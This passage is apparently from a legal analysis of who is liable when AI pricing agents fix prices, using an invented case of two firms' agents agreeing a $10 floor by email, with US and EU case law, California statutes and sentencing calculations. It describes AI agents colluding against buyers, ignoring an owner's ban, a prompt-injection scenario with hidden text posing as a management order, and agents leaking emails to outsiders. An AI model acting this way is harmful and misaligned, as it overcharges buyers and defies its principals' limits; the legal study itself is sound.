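A judge who finds none of the labels quite right could ask whether the reasons for holding employers liable also apply to owners of AI agents. Some apply more strongly to AI agents than to employees. In *New York Central*, the court reasoned that a company can act only through others and should answer for the powers it delegates and profits from. Company A delegated its pricing to software and took in an extra $3 million. If the software's decisions did not count as A's, the law would treat a company that automated its pricing as no longer setting the prices it charged.

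The pressure for profit that worried the *Hilton* judges is also present in B's case, since profit was the only goal in the prompt. Their scepticism about company policies applies less well to an AI agent, which has no bonus to lose. The agent may still ignore a ban, for example because it loses track of the instruction during a long task. An owner can measure how often this happens before deployment, so a court should ask for that evidence instead of assuming that bans don't work.

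The *Hilton* judges also thought that individual culprits were hard to find and that senior managers had probably known. This is the weakest of the reasons here, because message logs can identify which AI agent sent an email and when, and the managers in the invented case did not know. The related fear of scapegoats is stronger. As Air Canada's argument suggests, software is easier to blame than a purchasing agent, who can testify about what his manager told him to do. Software is also cheaper to replace.

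Nobody can punish the AI agent instead, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, as Cheong and colleagues observe. Unless a member of staff was at fault, the owner is the only party left to punish.

Liability should also encourage supervision, and owners can supervise software better than employers can supervise people. Desai and Riedl emphasise APIs, the interfaces through which one program can use another, because they let an owner restrict what an AI agent can do. A could have blocked email to its competitors' addresses, whereas no employer can stop a sales manager from making a phone call at the weekend. But deterrence works well only if the person who pays can predict the behaviour, a point Kolt takes from other scholars. Where an owner cannot tell which precautions will work, liability becomes a general cost of using AI agents, though it still falls on the firms that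 collected the overcharge.

However, the doubts about convicting a careful employer are stronger here, because the railway's managers knew they were granting refunds, while A's staff were careless at worst.

### What falls within an AI agent's work

If courts borrow the employee rule, they will need a substitute for scope of employment. Cheong and colleagues argue that the usual test does not work for AI agents, because it depends on things like drunkenness, fatigue or private motives, which the agents do not have. They mention that intoxication can fall within the scope of employment for seamen but not for truck drivers.

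The case they cite for this, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), actually suggests a test that does not depend on motives. A drunk sailor returning to his ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, flooding and damaging the dock. He was plainly not trying to serve his employer, the government. The appeals court held the government liable anyway because drunken sailors are a risk that comes with docking a ship and its crew. For software, the test would be whether the task and powers the owner gave the AI agent made this type of harm more likely.

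A's emails easily meet that test, since A set prices, had a profit goal and could send email. An AI agent that only schedules deliveries is a less clear case. If it wrote to a rival about prices, it would resemble the night porter who phones another hotel. But if its owner had also given it access to the pricing system, it should not matter that the owner called it a delivery scheduler.

Owners can narrow the scope of an agent's job in advance by limiting which work it does, but not by limiting how it does that work. In *voestalpine*, the representative's job covered Italy, and the General Court refused to attribute to his client what he did at cartel meetings about other markets. It cut the fine from €22 million to €7.5 million. A's ban on contact with rivals limited how the work was done, and under *Hilton* such a ban is no defence. If a firm could avoid liability by writing "you are not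 authorised to break the law" in every prompt, employer liability would disappear.

#### An AI agent that a rival manipulates

Outsiders can redirect an AI agent more easily than they can redirect an employee, because the agent may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Cheong and colleagues describe AI agents that disclosed 124 emails after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. In another case, someone obtained administrator access just by copying a display name.

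Suppose that A's email had contained hidden text disguised as an order from B's management to charge $10. B would compare itself to a company whose manager took a bribe, which may take the manager's conduct outside the scope of employment. The comparison is poor because a bribed manager knowingly betrays his employer, whereas B's AI agent would have been trying to do its job on false information. An employee deceived by a swindler is still acting within the scope of employment. B would do better to argue that it never agreed to anything, since it only carried out what looked like an order from its own management.

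That defence would not fit the invented case, because the email only offered B a profitable deal, and an AI agent that accepts a good offer has not been hijacked. Where the facts are less clear, a rerun like the one suggested for C could show whether B's AI agent still accepts the offer without the suspicious text.

#### An AI agent that pursues a goal nobody set

Courts hold an employer liable for harm a delivery driver causes on a small detour for lunch, but not for harm he causes after abandoning his round to visit a friend in another town, which lawyers call a frolic. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents that change their own goals without checking with the user, which Yao calls autonomous drift. The user would then no longer be liable, and the developer would answer for a defective product.

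Yao would identify drift from the log of the AI agent's actions. A court would ask whether a person had set an overall objective, whether a chain of smaller steps connects that objective to the harmful act, whether the act was within the AI agent's permissions, and whether it was risky enough to require confirmation that nobody gave. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not authorised the payment, but it was a route to the goal he had set, so Yao does not class it as drift.

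The result is the same for A's email. A set the goal of maximum profit and allowed its AI agent to send email, and a price floor is an obvious, though illegal, way to reach that goal. Yao compares unauthorised means of this kind to the methods of an independent contractor and would assign responsibility to the developer or deployer that left the AI agent so unconstrained. A is the deployer, so the comparison would help it little.

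Real drift would occur if, for instance, A's AI agent started to treat the $10 price as a goal in itself and turned away sales that would have earned A more. Even then, the comparison with a frolic has a serious weakness. The driver who visits a friend has a purpose of his own, and his victims can sue him. An AI agent's victims could sue only the developer, and US product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not overcharges. A's customers might recover nothing while A kept their money. A court would also have to decide what the AI agent's goal had become, often from unreliable reasoning text.

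### What California's AB 316 rules out

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was added by AB 316, signed by the governor in October 2025.

The statute defines AI broadly and is not specific to cartels. Its author spoke mainly of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But one of the bill's supporters listed price collusion among the harms that concerned it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

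Technology and business groups feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system worked. Legislators responded in September 2025 with amendments that clarify what defendants may still present, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, may offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. A could therefore still try to shift some of the blame to whoever built its AI agent.

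AB 316 may have a modest practical effect on price-fixing cases. The Judiciary Committee stresses in its analysis that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. A could not tell a California jury that it is not responsible because the AI agent acted alone, but it could still argue that there was never an agreement because there was no meeting of minds between anyone at A and anyone at B. AB 316 does not clearly bar that argument, since A would be denying an element of the claim rather than raising a defence. The statute also protects A's right to present evidence about foreseeability, but this would do little to help A, because price fixing is illegal whether or not the firm could have foreseen it.

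The statute also covers only civil claims. Because it is state law, it would probably matter in a suit under California's antitrust statute but not in one under the Sherman Act.

No court appears to have applied AB 316 in a published ruling yet. The Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument that the statute bars, and the law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute only makes explicit what courts would probably have held. It may mainly save A's customers the cost of litigating the point. A Texas law that took effect on the same day, by contrast, emphasises intentional misconduct more than harmful results, according to Baker Botts. An owner who knew nothing of the collusion would have a stronger defence under that approach.

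### Whose act the emails were

In a US damages claim, a court should treat the emails as the acts of A and B. The tool view is the safest basis for doing so because it follows the current Restatement and does not require the court to decide whether software can be an employee. A's ban does not change that result, wherever A wrote it down.

An EU authority could treat each AI agent as part of the undertaking that deployed it, as the General Court did with the sales representative. If a court insisted on the contractor test instead, B would be in a worse position than A under the third ground, because B took no precautions and could hardly deny that it had accepted the risk. Either way, the authority could fine both firms for negligence without proving that anyone knew of the deal.

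A US prosecutor would have trouble proving a crime for the first ten months. Under the tool view there is an act but no guilty mind, and under the employee view there is a guilty mind only if a court is willing to find one in software. Carelessness is not enough after *Gypsum*. The prosecutor might still succeed by proving that someone at A suspected a deal and deliberately avoided looking, which US courts can treat as knowledge, but nothing in the file suggests that anyone did.

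The position changes in month eleven, once a manager at A has read the emails and knows that the firm's price is based on an agreement with B. If that manager leaves the price at $10, A is knowingly carrying on the agreement, and the prosecutor no longer needs a theory about what software can know.

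## Divide responsibility among owner, developer, pricing vendor and staff

If a court treats the emails as the acts of A and B, the two firms will look for someone to share the damages. Their customers overpaid by $5 million, which a US court would triple to $15 million. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, not only for its own sales. If A settles early for $3 million, B can be left owing the other $12 million. B cannot recover any of that from A, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right to contribution from one another. EU law does not triple damages, and it lets a firm that has paid more than its share recover from the others according to their relative responsibility.

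A developer or vendor found to be part of a US conspiracy can therefore be liable for the full $15 million, however small its role. Before ruling that it was, a judge would want to know what it controlled, what it knew and what it gained. No statute sets these out as a test, but most rules on sharing liability depend on at least one of them, usually knowledge.

### Pricing vendors

Lawyers compare a cartel organised through a common supplier to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its separate deals with competing firms are the spokes, and an agreement among those firms is the rim. US courts look for the rim before they condemn the arrangement as price fixing, since without it the firms may only be buying from the same company.

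The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the government's case against RealPage, the rent-pricing company. The government alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage's software, and that each agreed with RealPage to use the software in a way that aligned their rents. The case therefore did not depend entirely on an agreement among the landlords themselves. The shared data included signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. The complaint alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew what the product was for, and quoted their saying about a rising tide lifting all ships.

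A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It sets different rules for running the software and for training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public information but, with narrow exceptions, not the private data of competing properties. RealPage may still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price cuts must match the limit on price increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and RealPage must help the government in its case against the remaining landlords.

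RealPage denies any wrongdoing, and the federal settlement leaves the government's legal theory untested. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a lawsuit by renters against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A judge in Tennessee ruled that five attorneys general could still seek fines and injunctions but could not claim again on behalf of residents covered by those settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. North Carolina's case was still active when WSOC-TV reported on the federal settlement.

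The government has also put duties on the software's users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. If Willow Bridge uses another company's pricing software, it must either get the vendor to certify that the product does not rely on rivals' private data or accept a monitor. It also must not agree with a competing manager to use a particular product. This division is sensible because the vendor knows how the software works and the user decides whether to buy it, but a certificate about data would not have stopped A's AI agent from writing an email.

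#### When firms merely share a vendor

*Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) shows how much a vendor and its clients can do without breaking US law. Cendyn licensed software that recommended room rates to Caesars, Wynn and other hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip. It advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. But the hotels had adopted the software one at a time over about a decade, and the guests who sued did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another.

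In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the trial judge found no plausible agreement among the hotels that licensed Cendyn's pricing software, and the guests who had sued abandoned that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the licences left every hotel free to undercut the others. It compared Cendyn to a tax adviser with several hotel clients. Even a hotel that knew its rivals used the software could lawfully buy it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), so the ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states.

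The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts an increasingly common practice from scrutiny, even though experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices. The comparison with a tax adviser is strained, because advice about deductions does not affect what the hotel next door charges, whereas a vendor that prices rooms for both hotels can influence how each responds to the other. Still, the decision is narrower than it may appear, since the judges accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, and did not have to consider pooled data.

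#### New statutes on shared pricing software

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to vendors. *California Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2025) prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, the term covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The statute separately prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a price such an algorithm recommends.

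California's main prohibition adds little because it still requires a conspiracy. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) recounts that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on rivals' nonpublic data. The change to court procedure may do more, because plaintiffs suing under the state's antitrust statute no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. If the only proof of a deal is in two firms' message logs, customers may need that lower threshold to get far enough in a lawsuit to demand the logs. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

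It is less clear whether AB 325 covers two firms that build their own pricing agents on the same developer's model. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an assurance that proprietary tools remain unaffected. Each firm would have its own prompt and data, but both would use the same underlying technology to read competitors' prices. A plaintiff could argue that this fits the wording of the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm, but would still have to show a conspiracy.

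New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from adjusting rents on the recommendation of software, according to RealPage's legal challenge, as quoted by Patterson Belknap. RealPage argues that the ban violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026, the state was still asking a federal court to dismiss the suit (Monterose, 2026, *NY Pushes Bid To Nix RealPage's Suit Over Rental Pricing Law*).

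#### Vendors and their users in the EU

Companies can be liable under EU law for taking part in a cartel even if they don't sell the product whose price was fixed. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastics additives, collected their sales figures and offered to settle disputes between them. The European Commission fined it €348,000 for its part in two cartels, setting lump sums because it had no sales of the additives from which to calculate a fine. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), holding that Article 101 applies to firms outside the affected market. But the consultancy knew exactly what its clients were doing, so the ruling does not establish that every supplier of software to a cartel is a member of it.

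*Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking platform run by the company Eturas. The platform's administrator sent a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but had to take extra technical steps. The Lithuanian authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

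The Court of Justice held that sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency knew of the cap. A national court could presume knowledge from the message together with other evidence, but the agency could answer that it had never received or opened it. An agency that did know was presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless, for instance, it objected publicly, reported the plan or consistently gave bigger discounts. *Eturas* therefore offers a defence to an owner whose vendor quietly imposes a price rule on it. It is less useful to an owner whose own AI agent negotiated the rule, because not having read a message does not change what the agent did on its behalf.

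The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority intervened before Visma Dinero's AI assistant reached the market. The assistant compared a company's margins and costs with averages for its industry and region, and could advise the company to consider raising prices if it was below average. The authority raided Dinero in June 2025 after seeing its marketing, and Dinero switched off the features. In *Visma Dinero’s AI Assistant Had Potential to Harm Competition in Multiple Markets* (2026), the authority concluded that the exchange of information may break competition law, and reported that Dinero had halted the launch.

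The advice to Copenhagen carpenters, which Bristows cites as an example of what the assistant suggested, comes from a LinkedIn post by Dinero's chief executive. The post listed suggestions that the assistant could already make or would make soon. Only selected users had tried the product, so the case is evidence about the risks of a design rather than about what carpenters charged. The authority also warned that businesses could be accountable for using such a tool, even if it showed them only averages. Those businesses could hardly rely on *Eturas*, because the comparison with their competitors would have appeared on their screens.

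### Developers

A developer is further from the market than a pricing vendor, but it can have more influence over how an AI agent behaves. Andon Labs' vending-machine tests suggest this, because models with the same goal differed in how readily they proposed or accepted price fixing.

Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep extensive and hidden, though incomplete, influence over an AI agent while it supposedly acts for its user. For example, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer could use instructions the shopper never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Agency law is designed for one party who delegates and another who acts, so it has no obvious place for a company that secretly shapes the delegate's conduct.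 Lee would adapt existing doctrines, including the duty of loyalty, to take developers into account.

That diagnosis fits A's case better than the remedy does, because A's AI agent was entirely loyal to A and its fault was in how it treated buyers on A's behalf.

Courts have faced a similar question when one company lends a worker to another. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting and flooded a factory. England's Court of Appeal held both the company that employed him and the company directing the work liable, because each was entitled to control what he did. A judge could apply that reasoning to a developer that hosts its model and can block particular uses. It would be harder to apply where the developer has released the model for anyone to run and can no longer intervene.

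#### Routes to a developer

US product liability law generally does not cover overcharges. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for overcharges. Maarten Herbosch, whose work the Regulatory Review summarises, would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help show what was wrong with a model, but it would not widen the kinds of loss buyers can recover.

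Negligence has a similar limit, because US courts generally do not let people sue over carelessness that cost them only money, though there are exceptions. Buyers would also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests how a court might investigate this. The court would examine the AI system's goals, ability to predict consequences and safety features as evidence about the people who built and deployed it, then map how each of them contributed to the harm. The safety features would indicate how careful the developer had been. A developer that tested for price fixing and trained its model to refuse would be in a much better position than one that never checked.

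Legislators could instead place legal duties on the AI agents themselves, as Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors propose, without necessarily making the agents legal persons. Under their proposal, AI agents for high-stakes uses should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would advance their principals' goals. Somebody would still have to decide which company pays when an agent fails to comply.

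The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The emails were unintended, since nobody at the developer wanted them, but agreeing on a price may not count as an action "against" the people who later pay it. The phrase more clearly covers a model that breaks into another company's computers. As of early December 2026, the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

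#### Objections to making developers pay

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every market in which customers will use it. The developer may not know that A sells anything, let alone who A's rivals are. Developers could also argue, as Mukherjee and Chang anticipate, that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible for one customer's misuse when the tool has many legitimate uses, an argument borrowed from copyright law.

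This objection is persuasive if foreseeability means predicting a particular cartel, but weaker if it means predicting the kind of harm. Anthropic has published a test in which AI agents told to maximise profit agreed on price floors, so it can hardly call such behaviour unimaginable. A developer does not need to know A's market to reduce the risk that its model will email a competitor offering to fix prices.

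A better reason for caution is the size of the liability relative to the developer's fee. If A paid its developer $5,000 to run the model for ten months, liability for $15 million would be 3,000 times that fee. The developer might respond by training the model to refuse price agreements, which would help buyers. It might also forbid all pricing work or start reading its customers' business messages, and it is not obvious that either would do more good than harm. A legislator who wants developers to take more care could require testing for collusion, or cap their liability, without making them guarantors of every price.

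### Staff

A person who fixes prices for an employer is personally liable too. In *United States v. Wise* (1962), prosecutors charged an officer of a dairy company with conspiring to eliminate price competition in the Kansas City milk market. The trial judge dismissed the charge because the officer had acted only for his company. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal, as the *Michigan Law Review* recounts in *Corporations-Officers and Directors-Liability for Representative Acts Under the Sherman Act*. An officer who knowingly orders, authorises or helps carry out the offence is liable even when acting only for the company.

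The word "knowingly" separates David Topkins, who wrote code to carry out a deal he had made himself, from the staff of A and B. The person who configured A's AI agent gave it a lawful instruction to maximise profit and did not know what would follow. Nobody at either firm knowingly took part in the first ten months, so nobody could be prosecuted under *Wise* for that period. From month eleven, however, a manager who knows of the emails and leaves the price unchanged could face prosecution along with the company.

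US law sometimes punishes managers for violations they did not know about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation. The food-law offence did not require knowledge, and the fine was small. Applying that rule to a felony that carries up to ten years in prison would be much harder to defend, particularly while the best ways to control AI agents are still uncertain.

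The UK has a milder sanction that fits carelessness better. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court can ban a director from running companies for up to 15 years if their company broke competition law and their conduct makes them unfit. The court can consider whether the director should have known of the breach. The CMA pursued disqualification in the Trod case, as Bristows notes, though people had made the agreement in that case. A director who gave an AI agent control of prices and ignored an 11% increase for ten months might be at risk even if they never saw an email. The ban would not apply to a junior employee who only wrote the prompt.

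### What contracts can shift

A party that is legally liable may shift some of the cost to another by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. An owner could ask its vendor to indemnify it against claims over anything the AI agent does without instructions. The vendor may instead ask the owner to indemnify it, arguing that the owner chose the goal. Software suppliers also commonly cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid them over a year. With the invented $5,000 fee, such a cap would leave A to pay nearly all of its share of a $15 million judgment.

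Defendants can also agree among themselves how to split a judgment, which partly makes up for the lack of contribution in US law. If A and B shared the $15 million in proportion to their sales, A would pay $9 million and B $6 million. None of these arrangements binds buyers, who can still sue whichever firm the law makes liable. If a vendor that promised an indemnity is insolvent, the owner bears the loss.

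Penalties are harder to pass on. Nobody can serve another person's prison sentence, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse a fine because reimbursement would weaken the punishment. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the supermarket chain Safeway tried to recover a competition penalty from directors and employees whom it blamed for the infringement. England's Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the liability was personal to the company. Courts are more likely to enforce an indemnity for damages when the owner knew nothing of the collusion, but a US court may still refuse to enforce one for price fixing.

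### Two versions of the invented case

In the first case, A and B built their own AI agents on models from different developers. A's developer controlled how readily its model would propose a price floor, and may have known from tests that the model sometimes proposed one. The developer did not know about the emails, and it earned the same fee whether the price was $9 or $10. B's developer is in much the same position, except that its model accepted an offer instead of making one. Under current US law, A and B would probably bear the whole $15 million. Their customers' claims against the developers would probably fail because the loss is purely financial.

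A might still sue its developer under their contract, and the investigator's file would matter again. If A had put its ban on contact with rivals in the prompt, it could argue that the model failed to follow a plain instruction. If the ban was only in the handbook, the developer would reply that the model had not broken any instruction it was given. Even if A won, the liability cap would probably limit what it could recover.

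Now suppose that A and B rented the same vendor's pricing agent. The vendor wrote the prompt, ran the software for both firms and stored both sets of messages, so it had more control than either developer in the first version. It charged 1% of sales, so the overcharge raised its fee modestly, from $450,000 to $500,000. What the vendor and its clients owe depends largely on how the two agents kept the price high.

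| How the shared vendor's AI agents reached $10 | Likely US result | Likely EU result |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the floor by email | A and B liable for damages; the vendor too if it joined the agreement | A and B liable; the vendor too if it knew and contributed |
| They used each firm's private data to set the other's price | A claim like the one against RealPage, which no court has decided | Probably an unlawful exchange of information |
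| They used only public prices and each firm's own data | Probably lawful under *Cendyn* | Probably lawful without contact or a common rule that the owners knew of |

A and B could not rely on *Cendyn*, because the hotels won that case when nobody showed an agreement among them, and the emails are direct evidence of one. The vendor has a better defence, since it can argue that it sold the same product to two customers and that their AI agents made the deal. That argument would fail if, for example, one of its support engineers had read the emails in month three and the vendor, now aware of the floor, had kept running the service and collecting its percentage. In the EU, its position would then resemble AC-Treuhand's. In the US, a jury could infer that it had joined the conspiracy, which would make it liable for up to $15 million on a contract worth $500,000.

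If the vendor had instead built a $10 minimum into the software without telling anyone, the owners would bear less responsibility. In Europe, A and B could cite *Eturas* and argue that they never knew of the rule. In the US, their customers would have trouble proving any agreement between the two firms, though the customers might have a claim against the vendor under California's statute if it had coerced the firms into charging that price. The firms' claim of ignorance would become less credible the longer they saw their prices stop falling at exactly $10.

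## Judge what credit a compliance programme should earn

A's written policy does not free it from liability, but US prosecutors consider a firm's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, and the judge considers the programme again at sentencing. Credit at the charging stage matters more to A because it can spare the company a conviction, whereas credit at sentencing only reduces the fine. Neither reduces the damages that A owes its customers.

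### Credit when prosecutors decide on charges

Latham & Watkins' *Antitrust Division Updated Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) describes the approach of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before 2019 as "winner-take-all". The first cartel member to report could escape prosecution, and the others got no credit for their programmes. In July 2019, Makan Delrahim, then head of the Division, announced that prosecutors would start to consider programmes when deciding whether to bring charges. A company that had invested seriously in compliance and cooperated when its programme failed could now hope for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government files charges but drops them if the company meets certain conditions for a set period.

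The Division publishes the questions its prosecutors should ask, and it revised them in November 2024. Davis Polk's *DOJ Antitrust Division updates its corporate compliance guidance* explains that they apply at both charging and sentencing. Prosecutors first ask whether the programme prohibited criminal antitrust violations, whether it detected this one and helped the company report it promptly, and what part senior managers played. A has a good answer about its managers, but its programme took ten months to detect the collusion.

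The 2024 revision added questions about whether a company's risk assessment covers AI and pricing software, and whether its compliance staff understand the tools it uses. According to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ Antitrust Division updates guidance regarding evaluation of corporate compliance programs* (2024), prosecutors also look for compliance staff who took part in "the deployment of AI and other technologies". A company whose sales department installed a pricing agent without telling anyone in compliance would do badly on these questions.

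Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Updates Guidance on Antitrust Compliance Programs* (2024) notes that the revision followed one by the Department's Criminal Division two months earlier. Criminal Division prosecutors ask how quickly a company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. That is probably the most useful question for a case like A's, because it has a numerical answer.

Linklaters' *Updated guidance from the DOJ Antitrust Division on corporate compliance programs* adds that the guidance now extends to civil matters. In a civil case, a good programme may persuade the Division that a monitor is unnecessary.

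### A's fine under the US guidelines

If A is convicted, the judge starts from the federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory. The judge multiplies a base fine by two numbers to get the bottom and top of a range, as set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025).

The base fine is the largest of three amounts. The first comes from a table of offence levels and would be at most $400,000 for A. The second is A's gain of about $3 million. The third is normally the loss A caused, but for price fixing the guidelines replace it with 20% of affected commerce. A sold $30 million of the product at the fixed price, so the third amount is $6 million, which becomes the base fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), in force since November, raised the dollar thresholds in the tables for inflation but did not change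 the 20% rule.

A's lawyers might dispute the base, because loss ordinarily counts only to the extent that the organisation caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If that limit also applied to the 20%, and nobody at A was even reckless, the base would fall to the $3 million gain and the range would halve. The argument is weak, because the price-fixing rule replaces the loss figure without repeating the limit, and a conviction already requires proof of knowledge.

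The multipliers depend on a culpability score, which starts at 5. A score of 5 gives multipliers of 1 and 2, so A's range is $6 million to $12 million. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, which lowers the score to 2. That would normally give multipliers of 0.4 and 0.8, but in antitrust cases neither may be lower than 0.75. A's range therefore becomes $4.5 million to $4.8 million.

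The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) explains this floor. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest possible fine is 15% of affected commerce, which exceeds the average overcharge of 10%. Without the floor, a cartel member with enough credits could pay less than it had gained.

The floor also makes a programme less valuable to a company that has other credits, such as the two points taken off for fully cooperating and accepting responsibility.

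| Firm and circumstances | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no effective programme | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $6m to $12m |
| A, effective programme | 2 | 0.75 to 0.80 | $4.5m to $4.8m |
| A, cooperates, no effective programme | 3 | 0.75 to 1.20 | $4.5m to $7.2m |
| A, cooperates, effective programme | 0 | 0.75 to 0.75 | $4.5m |
| B, no effective programme | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $4m to $8m |

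If A cooperates, its programme saves it at most $2.7 million, and nothing if the judge would have chosen the bottom of the range anyway. Most convicted organisations earn points for cooperating or accepting responsibility. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that, of 36 organisations sentenced under the fine rules in fiscal 2025, 15 cooperated and another 14 accepted responsibility.

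Judges have rarely given credit for a programme. Watnik (2023) cites *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's thirty-year review, for the finding that 10.4% of convicted organisations had a programme but only 0.5%, or 11 organisations, received a lower score for it. This could mean that judges demand too much, or that mainly companies with poor programmes reach sentencing because prosecutors seldom charge those with good ones, and the figures don't show which.

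A programme that falls short of "effective" may still help a little, because judges can consider partial compliance when they choose a figure within the range. A might therefore argue for something near $6 million. However, under the guidelines a company that led the cartel should ordinarily pay more within the range, and A's AI agent proposed the floor. The judge must also add any gain that A has not repaid and will not repay, though the damages A pays would probably cover that.

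### When no person took part

Under the guidelines, the involvement of senior people increases the score and may rule out credit for the programme. These rules assume that people set prices. They define an "agent" of the organisation as an individual authorised to act for it, and treat an individual with authority to set prices as having "substantial authority".

Suppose that A has 300 employees and that a sales manager with authority over prices had sent the email. His involvement would add two points, for a score of 7 and a range of $8.4 million to $16.8 million. The court would also presume that A's programme was not effective, though A could try to rebut this. If the head of sales had sent the email, his involvement would add three points instead of two, for a range of $9.6 million to $19.2 million, and A would normally lose any chance of credit.

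None of this applies when an AI agent does the same job, because software is not an individual. A's score stays at 5, and A can still earn credit for its programme. A company that moves pricing from people to software therefore gets a substantial discount under the guidelines, which the Commission cannot have intended.

Part of this difference is justified. The Commission adds points for managers partly because their involvement is a breach of trust, and software does not hold a position of trust in that sense. The presumption against the programme applies for a different reason. If whoever sets a company's prices joined a cartel, the programme evidently failed to reach the most important decision-maker. This is equally true when an AI agent sets the prices, so the Commission could sensibly extend the presumption to software without extending the extra points.

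A's managers may also be implicated, because the guidelines cover anyone who was "willfully ignorant" of the offence. The guidelines define this as failing to investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to do so. A head of sales who saw the price rise by 11% and stay there while costs were unchanged, but never asked why, might fit that definition. A would then face the range of $9.6 million to $19.2 million even though no person had taken part.

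An exception could restore A's credit. It applies if the person running the compliance programme reports directly to the board, the programme found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody responsible for the programme was involved. A's monitoring meets the discovery condition. If the exception applied, three points would be added for the head of sales and three taken off for the programme, putting A back at $6 million to $12 million.

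The fine also depends on the prosecutor's theory of the crime, and the theory that is easier to prove may lead to a much smaller fine. If a court attributes the AI agent's knowledge to A, the offence covers all ten months and no individual need have taken part. If the prosecutor relies instead on a manager who read the emails in month eleven and left the price at $10, the case is much easier to prove, but an individual at A is then guilty and the affected commerce may be far smaller. One month's sales are $3 million, which gives a base fine of only $600,000. Even with the head of sales involved, the range would be about $1 million to $1.9 million.

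### Why the European Commission gives no credit

The European Commission does not reduce fines for compliance programmes, as it states in *Compliance Matters*, a 2012 brochure for businesses. In 1988, however, it reduced a fine on British Sugar, partly because the company had adopted a programme. Ten years later, it found that British Sugar had been coordinating prices with rivals during the same period, and treated the programme as a reason to increase the new fine.

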